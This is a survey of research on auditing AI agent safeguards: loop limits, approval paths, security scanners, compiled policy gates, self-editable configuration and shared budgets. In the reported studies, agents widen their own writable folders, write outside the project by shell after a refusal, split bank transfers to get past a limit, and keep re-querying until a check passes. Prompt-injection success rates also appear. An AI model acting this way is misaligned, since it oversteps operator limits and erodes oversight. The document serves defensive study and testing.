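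A careful judgment about trust protects against authors who lie, but Shi and colleagues point out that mismatches also arise when code changes and nobody updates the description. An honest author can leave a read-only label on a tool that now writes files.

Labels can also change after a user has decided to trust a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertise. Two in five of those that changed did so silently. The registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions that hosts depend on. Under the specification, servers that support change notifications should send one when their list of tools changes, but only to hosts that have subscribed.

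The blog post proposes a useful test for new annotations: one that is valuable only when true should be a contract that another component enforces. The existing read-only hint fails this test whenever a host uses it to skip a prompt. If the server runs on the user's own machine, a sandbox could enforce the hint by blocking writes. A host can't sandbox a remote server, and Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the registry in August 2026 were available only remotely.

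It makes sense for an audit to record wrong labels separately and to count a failed safeguard only when a host skipped a promised approval prompt because of the label. If the host's documentation states that tools marked read-only run without approval, skipping the prompt does not break an explicit promise. But a user of a setting called "ask before changes" would still reasonably consider it broken, so the case belongs in the failure rate based on what users would understand the setting to do.

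The studies don't report what share of the tools marked safe are actually unsafe, which is the number a host most needs. Yao and colleagues come closest, but they started from destructive tools and counted those labeled safe. To measure this share, researchers could sample tools marked read-only, use a detector like DCIChecker to check that label against each tool's code, and run a subset in a scratch environment to see what they change.

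## Static analysis of loop limits and other checks

A turn limit on an inner loop does not stop an outer loop from restarting it. Hou and colleagues' scanner, IAL-Scan, looks for such unlimited loops without running the program. Other analyzers examine approval steps and permission rules, and some researchers try to verify safeguards before anyone relies on them.

### Does the limit cover the loop?

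In this short program, an agent writes a draft and a model reviews it. If the review is negative, the agent starts again:

```
approved = false
while not approved:
    draft = run_agent(task, max_turns = 3)
    review = ask_model("Is this draft acceptable?", draft)
    approved = (review is "yes")
    task = task + review
```

The cap of three turns ends each run of the agent after at most three model calls. But every rejected draft starts a new run with a new limit of three. After ten rejections, the program may have made 30 model calls for drafts and 10 for reviews, and nothing guarantees that it will stop there. Someone who searched the code for "max_turns" would find the cap and could easily conclude that it limits the whole program.

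IAL-Scan analyzes a program like this in six steps:

1. Extract facts from the code. The scanner parses the Python files and records loops, model and tool calls, data that grows with each pass, limits and exits. Here it would record the outer loop, the agent run, the review, the growing task and the cap.

2. Model the framework's behavior. Agent frameworks can create a loop that is not visible as one in the developer's code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares which step may follow which, and those declarations can form a cycle. IAL-Scan has models of eight frameworks that translate such declarations into the same kinds of facts. They also attach each limit to the call or workflow that it governs, so the cap of three belongs to the agent run.

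3. Build a dependence graph. Its nodes include loops, costly calls and growing data, and its edges show what can lead to what.

4. Find cycles. The scanner looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It leaves exits and limits out of this search, because they affect whether a cycle ends and not whether it exists. It then drops cycles that do not involve costly calls or growing data, and common harmless ones such as a loop that reads pages of search results.

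5. Identify what controls continuation. This can be a fixed counter, a model's output, a tool's result, an error or some outside state. The example has an exit, but a model decides when to take it, so the exit guarantees nothing.

6. Decide whether a bound covers the cycle. A limit counts only if it constrains the repeated path itself. The cap applies inside the agent run and does not restrict the outer loop, so the loop is uncovered.

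Replacing the outer loop with one that allows at most five attempts would limit the cycle. The program could then make no more than 20 model calls, 15 for drafts and 5 for reviews.

GPT-5.5 reads the relevant code for the uncovered loops and discards likely false alarms, then people review the rest. One failure they confirmed is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the assistant's model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no cap on retries, no timeout and no limit on conversation length.

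### Five kinds of inadequate bound

IAL-Scan treats a loop as covered if it finds a verified limit, a framework's default limit or a limit that depends on configuration. Otherwise it assigns one of five labels. Hou and colleagues list these labels without defining each one, so the definitions below are interpretations, with examples based on the draft-and-review program:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
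|---|---|---|
| Missing | No limit applies to the loop | The outer loop has no counter or timeout |
| Weak | A limit exists but is too loose to be useful | The loop allows a million attempts |
| Disabled | The limit exists but is switched off | The maximum number of attempts is set to "none" |
| Ineffective | A limit is on but does not constrain the loop | The counter returns to zero before each attempt |
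| Bypassed | The limit works on one route, but the loop can repeat by another | An error handler restarts the loop without counting the attempt |

The inner cap of three fits "ineffective" best, since it is on and works but has no influence on the outer loop.

Anyone who reads the setting can see that a limit is disabled. An ineffective or bypassed limit is more misleading because the code contains a number that appears to be in force.

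### What IAL-Scan found

In the 6,549 repositories, the static steps found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to the 74 reports, and human reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Two reviewers labeled the reports independently and agreed on 94.6% of them.

They confirmed the failures by reading code, so they showed that the loops could continue indefinitely but did not observe any doing so. This is weaker evidence of harm than a documented case of overspending.

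All six false positives had a working limit that was hard to find in the code and that the scanner missed. Two workflows kept their step counters outside the loop body, and one agent relied on a default maximum of three iterations. Of the other three, one capped tool calls at two, one combined a retry budget with timeouts, and one always ended the conversation after two turns.

To learn what each component contributes, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the scanner again on the 264 projects:

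| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures included | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scanner | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No filter for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No bound-coverage check | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| No language-model filter | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

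The framework models and the language-model filter clearly matter, because false alarms rise sharply without them. The evidence that the bound-coverage check matters is much weaker. Removing it added only 25 candidates, and the resulting 70 reports included 60 of the confirmed failures. The complete scanner produced the same totals on one of its repeat runs.

The static steps found the same 340 candidates in all three runs, but the language model's choices varied. The complete scanner made 74, 73 and 70 reports, which included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The published precision of 91.9% comes from the first run. The list of 68 confirmed failures also came from that run, so any new failure found in a later run would have counted as a false alarm, and no later run could score above 68.

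The language model may be doing much of the bound checking itself, since it is allowed to discard a candidate for having a strong, finite limit. That would explain why the separate check made so little difference and why the results depend on the choice of model. Given the same 340 candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 78 and caught 54 of the 68 failures, while GPT-5.4-mini reported 136 and caught only 41.

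### Why 0.7% is not a prevalence estimate

In 47 of the 6,549 projects (0.7%), IAL-Scan detected a failure and a person confirmed it. This share leaves out any failures the scanner missed.

Hou and colleagues looked for missed failures with two simpler tools based on GPT-5.5, the coding agent Codex, which could explore a whole repository, and a program that sent files to the model one at a time. They examined 239 places in the code that only these tools had flagged, and confirmed seven additional failures. These included handwritten tool-call loops and conversations between agents without an effective limit on turns.

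The same data give a rough estimate of IAL-Scan's recall. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures that IAL-Scan found, so the two simpler tools together found between 50 and 68 of them, plus the seven that IAL-Scan missed. IAL-Scan therefore found between 88% (50 of 57) and 91% (68 of 75) of the failures that the other tools found.

That estimate is probably too high for the full set of projects, because the researchers ran the simpler tools only on the 264 where IAL-Scan's static steps had already found a candidate. Codex also reached its time or error limit on 75 of those, and the file-by-file program read only about a quarter of the Python files in full. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed failures. If 1% of them had one, the number of affected projects would rise from 47 to about 110, or 1.7% of the total.

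Even a perfect count would not show how often declared limits fail. The study does not break the 68 loops down by the five labels, so it does not report how many had a declared limit. Its names for the failure patterns suggest that most had none, though the names are too loose to support a count. Of the 68 loops, 54 belong to patterns described as "without bound" or "without turn bound". Another nine are workflow loops "without effective bound", which could include loops with a limit in the wrong place.

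Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of projects that declare a loop limit, which the study does not report either. IAL-Scan would be a good starting point for collecting both numbers, since it already labels each candidate.

### Proving that a loop ends

A developer could avoid searching for uncovered loops by writing the agent in a notation where every loop must have a limit. *$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) defines such a notation and proves that its loops end. The proof checker Coq has verified the proof.

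Each loop has a counter, n, that decreases by one each time the loop repeats. At zero, the loop returns its current result. By induction, a loop that starts at n makes at most n passes. A loop that starts at 0 makes none. If a loop that starts at n − 1 makes at most n − 1 passes, then one that starts at n makes at most one more, for a total of at most n.

This applies to the agent run in the example, which ends after three turns whether or not the model signals that it is finished. The outer loop has no iteration limit, so the developer would have to choose one to write the loop in this notation.

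The proof has two assumptions that matter in practice. One is that every model or tool call ends. The other is that each pass restarts the loop at most once. An agent that delegates to two copies of itself on every pass violates the second assumption, and the number of passes can then reach:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

With n = 20, that is more than a million passes, so a scaffold can enforce a limit on delegation depth exactly and still allow enormous spending.

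Liu also derives a cost limit, n times the price of the most expensive call. Twenty steps at $0.01 each would cost at most $0.20. The derivation counts one call per pass, but each pass makes a model call and then a tool call, so the two prices must be added if the tool also charges. The price per call must also be a true maximum, which is hard to know in advance when the conversation grows with every step.

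The proof covers the notation, not the frameworks people use. To apply the same ideas to existing agents, Liu wrote a checker for agent configuration files and ran it on 835 from GitHub. It classified 94.1% as structurally incomplete, meaning they lacked something the notation requires, such as a way to end the run. But when the checker read only the configuration, an estimated 46% of its warnings were wrong, often because the missing part was in the project's Python code. When it also read the code, its precision rose to between 96% and 100% on two samples.

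An auditor who reads only configuration files would therefore report many limits as missing when they exist elsewhere. The result also suggests that the 94.1% is a better measure of where developers put their limits than of how many agents can run forever.

### Approval steps on every path

Coverage also matters for confirmations. Suppose an agent drafts emails and sorts them into normal and urgent. Normal emails go to a person for approval, but urgent ones skip the approval step and go straight to the sending tool.

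*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can find this gap. The scanner extracts the workflow graph from code written for any of four frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. Its basic check passes if the graph contains a human-approval step anywhere, so it would accept the email agent. An optional, stricter check removes all approval steps and looks for a remaining route from the start to a sensitive tool. In the example, the sending tool is still reachable through the urgent branch, and the scanner can print that route for the developer.

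Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had built themselves. Of these, 55% violated a policy requiring human approval, and 27% had structural defects such as a step with no way forward. The researchers state that these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common the problems are.

The stricter check depends on an accurate graph. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies approval steps partly by their names. It could therefore count a step called "human_review" as human approval even if the step approves every call automatically, as OpenAI's sample loop does. The scanner can show that every route passes through a step, but someone still has to check what the step does.

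### Scanners for security weaknesses

Two other tools search agent code for a much wider range of security problems. Some of these problems are failed safeguards, but many are dangerous operations that no safeguard was meant to control.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian et al., 2026) combines four scanners with 57 rules. The scanners check for untrusted input that reaches dangerous operations in Python code, exposed passwords and keys, risky MCP configurations, and excessive privileges. The configuration rules are the most relevant to declared safeguards because they flag missing sandboxes, missing authentication and access to too many files.

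On 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95.2% and a precision of 87.0%. Semgrep, a general scanner that matches patterns in code, found 10 of the 42. Much of the difference comes from MCP configurations and exposed credentials, where Semgrep found almost nothing.

The researchers built the test set themselves, partly from published vulnerabilities and partly from patterns found in real agents, so the recall may not hold for ordinary projects. Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function, so that part of the analysis could miss a permission check in a separate helper function, which is a common arrangement.

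ClawAudit underwent a harder test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote its rules for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can control its files, browser and messaging apps. They collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, each with the code as it was before the fix. They used only the 229 advisories published before April 2026 to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, which can search for relationships between parts of a program. They then tested the rules and queries once on the other 217.

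The new rules raised recall on the test set from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. Results varied by type of weakness. The following figures cover all 446 advisories, including those used to write the rules:

| Weakness | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after | CodeQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | 23% → 58% | 9% → 81% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 31 | 16% → 84% | 16% → 81% |
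| Missing authorization | 18 | 17% → 67% | 0% → 83% |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | 13% → 38% | 13% → 50% |
| Too few limits on login attempts | 6 | 0% → 67% | 0% → 83% |

Incomplete lists of forbidden commands are hard to detect because the faulty code looks the same as correct code. A scanner can confirm that a list exists and that the program consults it, but it can't find a missing entry without a statement of what the list should contain. Deny rules that users write too narrowly are hard to detect for the same reason.

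Even the higher recall figures are generous, because the researchers counted an advisory as detected if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix changed. A rule that flags many harmless lines can score well this way. The test set also lacked comparable files without vulnerabilities, which would have shown how often the rules match by chance.

Low precision on current code suggests that this happens often. The two rule sets produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings on a June 2026 version of OpenClaw. A reviewer examined a sample of 25 from each, stratified by rule, and judged six of the 50 to be real matches, a precision of 12% (95% Wilson interval: 6% to 24%). All six came from narrow rules, and none came from the rules with the most findings. If the sample overrepresented the narrow rules, the precision over all findings would be lower.

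Two of the six matches concern a sandbox that is off by default and an authorization function that allows access by default, both easy to mistake for working safeguards. An auditor could get more from a few narrow rules for such cases than from the full set. Many of the false alarms arose because the rules used a variable's name to judge whether its content was untrusted, or because the protective check was in another part of the program.

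None of these scanners can determine how a safeguard behaves when several agents use it at once. For example, a budget counter may cover every call and still undercount when two calls update it at the same time. This error is easier to find by running the counter under load.

### Compiling a written policy into checks

A company could generate checks from its written policy and verify them before use, instead of auditing checks that developers wrote by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that does this. It turns sentences such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into rules for a gate, which inspects every tool call and allows or blocks it without using a language model.

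The compiler first divides the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause five times, choosing conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the available tools and their arguments. The compiler keeps the rules that pass this check and appear in a majority of the five sets of proposals, and writes them out with the policy sentences they came from.

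This is verification in a narrower sense than Liu's proof. The checks establish that a rule is capable of working, but not that it means the same as the policy sentence. They still found many faults in the proposals for two customer-service tests, one for an airline and one for a retailer:

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation applies to tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
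| The rule depends on an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool without a clear reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool. The rule therefore blocked the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have progressed. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

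When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate experiment, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A more capable commercial model also proposed rules with some of the same faults, so a better model does not remove the need for the checks.

A rule that never blocks anything is harder to notice than one that blocks everything. One such rule appeared when the researchers compiled policies for an office assistant. It was meant to prohibit writing to unknown recipients, but it read an argument called "recipient", while the email tool's argument was called "recipients". Although the rule was in the file and the gate consulted it on each call, the gate found no recipient to check and let every email through.

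Five of the six links between rules and tools in that set were inactive in this way. In tests with injected instructions, 7.7% of attacks succeeded with the gate, compared with 7.3% without it. The compiler now compares the arguments a rule reads with those the tool accepts, and replaces or removes any rule that cannot apply. No attack succeeded against the set compiled with this check. The two sets came from separate compilations, so the check may not explain the whole difference. But when the researchers applied only this repair to the old set and replayed the 41 attacks that had executed, the gate blocked an attacker's call in every one.

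On the customer-service tests, which involved no attacks, the gate greatly reduced policy violations. Yu and colleagues measured these with a separate set of handwritten rules and counted only calls that change data:

| | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

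The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. The handwritten rules require a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with the gate fall to 2.6% and 5.3%.

Most of the 40 remaining retail violations come from gaps in coverage. Twenty-one break two policy clauses for which the compiler produced no rule. Another 13 come from the tool that changes a customer's address, which the compiled confirmation rule does not cover. Nothing warns the operator when the compiler overlooks a clause, so a company could be relying on a safeguard that was never created.

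The gate can also block legitimate actions. On the office assistant's ordinary tasks, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 65.0%, and on a workplace messaging test it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Messaging tasks often require the agent to contact someone or open a link it found in a message, but the rules allow only targets the user named. In the customer-service tests, the gate did not significantly reduce task success.

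The static checks examine each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still block tools the other requires. The checks also don't cover the gate's own code, which the researchers have not released, so an outside auditor who can read every rule still cannot inspect the functions that decide whether a condition is true.

Some faults appear only when the rules are tested on real behavior. A telephone company instructed its agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every static check. The researchers then replayed recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed its task, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This replay needs no new model calls and is a simple form of the hybrid methods that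 combine static analysis with evidence from running agents.

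## Runtime tests that provoke a safeguard

A runtime test can end the same way whether a safeguard stopped the agent or the agent never tried anything forbidden. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, describes an experiment that ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in containers to test whether an agent could contact a host on the internal network. With a live model, Claude Code's agent did not try to contact the host in any of five runs. When a script replaced the model and issued a shell command, the command reached the host under all three programs, which showed that a safeguard was missing and that the live runs had not revealed it.

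Another experiment tested whether an agent overwrites a change that someone else has made to a file since the agent last read it. In the scripted runs, only Claude Code's own file-writing tool blocked the overwrite. The file tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the change, as did shell commands in all three programs. Yet the live model preserved the other person's change in all 99 valid runs, because it reread the file or only added text to the end. An auditor who saw only those 99 runs might wrongly conclude that Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have a safeguard against such overwrites.

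*Ring-0 by Default* counts an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent attempted it, and determines the outcome from the container's state. Each live test has only five runs, so even when all five agree, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of that outcome has a lower bound of 57%.

### An agent that can edit its own limits

*What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026), the current version of the self-configuration study cited earlier, applied attempt counting to a deployed scaffold. The scaffold gives every agent a tool for editing its own configuration file, and changes take effect at the next start. The study began with an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder it could not write to. The agent added the user's home directory to its own list of writable folders and created the file. Nothing stopped it, because the configuration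 tool accepted any setting.

The researchers then built a check into the tool to protect six settings:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| writeRoots | Folders that the agent's file tools may write to |
| allowFrom | Who may send the agent messages |
| server.host | The network address where the agent accepts requests |
| server.tokenEnv | Where the agent finds the token that authenticates callers |
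| policy.deny | Commands the agent may not run |
| untrusted.onMutate | Whether the agent may make changes after reading untrusted content |

The check rejects every change to the first five, even one that would tighten the limit, because the tool cannot always determine whether a new list is narrower or wider. For the sixth, it rejects only the value that turns the protection off. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the file outside the conversation.

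Twelve test requests targeted these settings. Six named the change directly, and six were indirect, describing a goal for which the shortest route was to change a protected setting. In one indirect request, the owner wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi and says the agent may change its own settings. The quick solution is to change server.host, which also exposes the agent to other machines on the network. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Luna changed server.host in five of six runs.

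Hossain and Mahmud compared the check with three versions of a written prohibition in the agent's instructions. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Protection | Indirect requests: attempted | Saved | Direct requests: attempted | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 8 | 17 of 36 | 17 |
| Prompt that names the settings | 10 of 36 | 10 | 0 of 36 | 0 |
| Prompt that names the effects | 0 of 36 | 0 | 19 of 36 | 19 |
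| Prompt that names both | 3 of 18 | 3 | 1 of 18 | 1 |
| Coded check, neutral tool descriptions | 3 of 36 | 0 | 23 of 36 | 0 |
| Coded check, usual tool descriptions | 0 of 35 | 0 | 25 of 36 | 0 |

Without protection, the model saved a forbidden value on 25 of 72 requests. Each single prohibition worked on requests that used the same terms and made no measurable difference to the others. The prompt that named the settings stopped every direct request, but the model still changed the forbidden setting in all six runs where a user asked it to use a token variable exported by a password manager. The prompt that named the effects stopped that change but made no measurable difference to direct requests. With a prompt that named both, the model saved forbidden changes in 4 of 36 runs, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same round of tests, but the researchers ran this version only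 once.

An auditor who tests a written rule with requests that repeat its wording could therefore see a perfect result and miss most of the problem. The coded check avoids this because it examines the change, not the request.

The rate of 25 in 72 comes from requests designed to provoke attempts. In pilot runs, where the requests did not give the agent permission to change its settings, it changed nothing. The incident that prompted the study also did not recur in 24 runs of the file request. Hossain and Mahmud describe the changes they saw as compliance, because the model did what the user literally asked.

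Other studies also find that agents break written rules much more often than enforced ones. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that in 20% to 78% of task runs, agents broke rules that code could have enforced, and that coded guardrails made those violations impossible. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of MCP tools in which agents made unauthorized calls at a rate of 48.5% to 68.5% when only a prompt restricted them. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced the rate to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and hiding the other tools from the model reduced it to zero. A model is unlikely to call a tool it cannot see, so the last result does not show whether the scaffold would reject such a call. A script could test this by sending the call directly.

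### What 0 of 167 supports

With the check on, GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model together attempted 65 forbidden changes in 167 cases, and the tool saved none of them. The 4.6% upper bound calculated earlier from those 65 attempts is too low, because the attempts came from at most 12 different requests. Counting each request as a single trial raises the bound to 22%.

But neither bound describes this check well, because its zero follows from the code. The tool compares each change with fixed rules and refuses any match before saving it, so the same change always gets the same result. The rules could still fail to cover some changes. To test this, Hossain and Mahmud sent 17 variants directly to the tool, such as settings with unusual capitalization or inside a larger block. The tool refused nine and saved eight. According to the scaffold's own access checks, seven of the eight did not widen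 any limit. The other gave the agent access to a shell.

They also wrote 17 requests for GPT-5.6 Luna meant to expose gaps. Without protection, the model saved a forbidden value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it tried to save a forbidden value in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. On one request, though, it enabled the shell, which the rules permit, in every valid run.

An agent with a shell can rewrite the configuration file without using the configuration tool. Hossain and Mahmud therefore limit their guarantee to changes made through the tool and advise anyone relying on the guarantee not to give the agent a shell. A second check when the scaffold loads the file would close this gap, but they have not built one. The coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* have a similar weakness. In the mode that bypasses approvals, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five live runs, although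 the experiment did not test whether the program then applied the new settings.

Legitimate changes succeeded in 42 of 67 cases with the check and 21 of 36 without it, so the check did not get its zero result by refusing everything. Most failures occurred because the model misunderstood the configuration format.

### Speech, attempt and effect

An agent's words are an even weaker guide to its actions. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting larger ones. They ran each request three ways: without tools, to see what the model said; with tools and a guard that blocked forbidden transfers, to count how many it attempted; and with tools but no blocking, to count how many went through.

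In one example, a user asks for a transfer of $2,000. Without tools, the model declines and cites the limit. With the guard on, the model tries to send the full amount and the guard blocks the call. When nothing blocks it, the model makes two transfers of $1,000.

Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation in text, but with tools it attempted or completed one on up to 85% of requests, depending on the type. Mistral 7B's text advice broke the policy in 2% to 18% of cases for three of the five request types, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models tested. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

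The paper's comparison of attempts and effects also doesn't support its conclusion that enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe intentions on requests that involved arithmetic. The paper reports that Llama attempted violations in 82% of these cases and completed them in 41%, but the 41% comes from runs in which nothing blocked the transfers.

The two figures may differ only because their denominator combines runs with the guard on and off. The study used 50 requests of each type in each setting, and both percentages are based on the combined 100 runs. If the model attempted violations on 41 of 50 requests in each setting and the guard blocked all 41 it faced, the totals would be 82 attempts and 41 executions. Yu and colleagues do not publish the counts needed to check this. Auditors can avoid the ambiguity by calculating attempts and executions from the same runs.

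### Advice and blocking

Some safeguards tell the model that something is wrong and let it decide what to do next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how well this works. Agents had to count the catalog records that matched two or three conditions. The catalog's software had faults, such as ignoring one of the conditions, that made it return a plausible but wrong count without reporting an error.

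The scaffold can detect many of these faults with two extra queries. Suppose a catalog contains 120 blood samples, 70 from women. The number of blood samples from women and the number not from women should add up to 120. If the catalog ignores the condition about sex, it returns 120 for both, and the total is 240.

In one version of the test, a language model judge saw the results of these queries and advised the agent. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but in 77.4% of the flagged runs the agent reported the flagged count anyway. With the judge's advice, 71.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% with no check. When the scaffold withheld the results that the judge flagged, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

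Dip and colleagues also compared ways of acting on the check without a judge:

| Response to a failed check | Seven open models (mean) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% wrong | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the result | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

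The open models' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, so they had not simply overlooked it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found in a test with forged claims that models sometimes acted despite recognizing the problem. In 25 of 509 executed actions, the model's response stated that the claim behind the action was forged. Other models in the study stopped after detecting a forgery.

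No rule forbade the agents from reporting a flagged number, so the 77.4% does not measure how often safeguards fail. Much of the improvement among the open models came from allowing them to give no answer. The result does show that a warning leaves the decision to the model. A warning was nearly enough for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's results, so the same safeguard could stop working when an operator switches models. An audit should therefore record separately whether a safeguard warns or blocks.

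When the catalog was faulty, blocking lowered the open models' share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the scaffold usually made them answer that the count could not be determined. Blocking did not reduce accuracy when the catalog worked. The check also misses faults that leave the totals consistent. On six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

An agent may also try another method after a refusal. When the scaffold rejected a failed count but left it visible, some agents kept sending other queries until one passed the check. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but the model wrote there with a shell command in all five live runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

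A safeguard that blocks actions can still include a language model. Claude Code and Codex CLI each have a mode in which a model reviews proposed actions. *Ring-0 by Default* replaced the reviewer's reply with five kinds of failure, including an empty answer and a dropped connection, and both programs failed closed, blocking the action every time. The experiment did not test how well the reviewers recognize harmful actions.

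### A budget that several agents share

Throttles need different tests, because a limit that works for one agent can fail when several use it at once. Suppose two agents share a budget of $1.00, of which they have spent $0.50, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.30:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $0.50, expects to reach $0.80 and starts its call | | $0.50 |
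| 2 | Waits for the reply | Reads $0.50, expects to reach $0.80 and starts its call | $0.50 |
| 3 | Gets the reply and records $0.30 | Waits for the reply | $0.80 |
| 4 | | Gets the reply and records $0.30 | $1.10 |

Both agents checked the budget before spending, and each check was correct for the number the agent read. The total still exceeded the cap because agent B checked before agent A had recorded its spending. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of the steps.

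The remedy is to check the budget and reserve the money in one step that no other agent can interrupt. Agent A would then reserve $0.30 before its call, agent B would find $0.80 already committed, and the scaffold would refuse B's call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, distinguishes this kind of reservation from a preliminary check, which reserves nothing. After the call, it replaces the reserved maximum with the measured usage. If it cannot measure the usage, it charges the maximum.

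In *Token Budgets*, Khan tested the race with three agents that each made a call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call normally cost $0.00023, and the versions that reserved money set aside $0.00031 for each call.

| Version | Cap | Agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
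| Budget divided among the agents | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided among the agents | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, written in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The four zeros are not equally informative. The second row is the fair comparison with the first, because only the lock and the reservation differ. In the third row, each agent's share of 20 units was less than the 31 it had to reserve, so the cap held but no work got done. In the fourth, three calls could not have exceeded a cap of 100, whichever counter was used. The last row had a much shorter prompt that used one unit per call, so the total could not have exceeded 60 there either. But only one agent ran, which shows that the lock enforced the reservations.

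The 30-of-30 result shows how the race works but is not an estimate of how often it happens in real products. Khan wrote the code to reproduce a known pattern and turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. In further tests, the unlocked counter exceeded the cap only when three calls cost more than the cap, so a developer who tests with a generous budget would never see the fault.

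The programming language Rust can rule out this mistake before the program runs. Khan's budget type does not allow two agents to hold the same money, and the compiler rejected all three attempts to translate the unlocked pattern. In other languages, the developer has to remember to add the lock.

### Limits that act too late

A single agent can also exceed a cap that the scaffold checks only after each call, as with the Agent SDK's spending cap. Khan gave one agent a $0.02 budget and a task that made it retry repeatedly. Five existing setups exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, but Khan's version, which reserves money first, never did.

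Three of the five setups (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited steps or turns, which does not cap spending. A limit of 20 steps binds if the agent stops after 20 steps, even if those steps cost more than the operator expected. Only the other two setups provide evidence about spending caps. They checked spending after each call, so they allowed one call too many, but they did not let the agent run away in a loop.

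Reserving first does not require special software. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the budget in all 30 single-agent runs. But the reservation has to cover the worst case, and Khan's default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost, so the scaffold can refuse calls that would have fit within the budget. In a live trial with a $0.05 budget, it completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent $0.0404.

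Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, also counted tokens after each call. They tested a team of three agents on 50 research topics and reported no violations of their "conservation" rule, which requires the agents' budgets to add up to no more than the total. But in one trial, an agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the scaffold stopped it. An agent can exceed its limit without breaking the rule, because the rule concerns how the scaffold divides the budget, not how much each agent spends. A reader who sees only "zero violations" could easily assume that no agent exceeded its limit.

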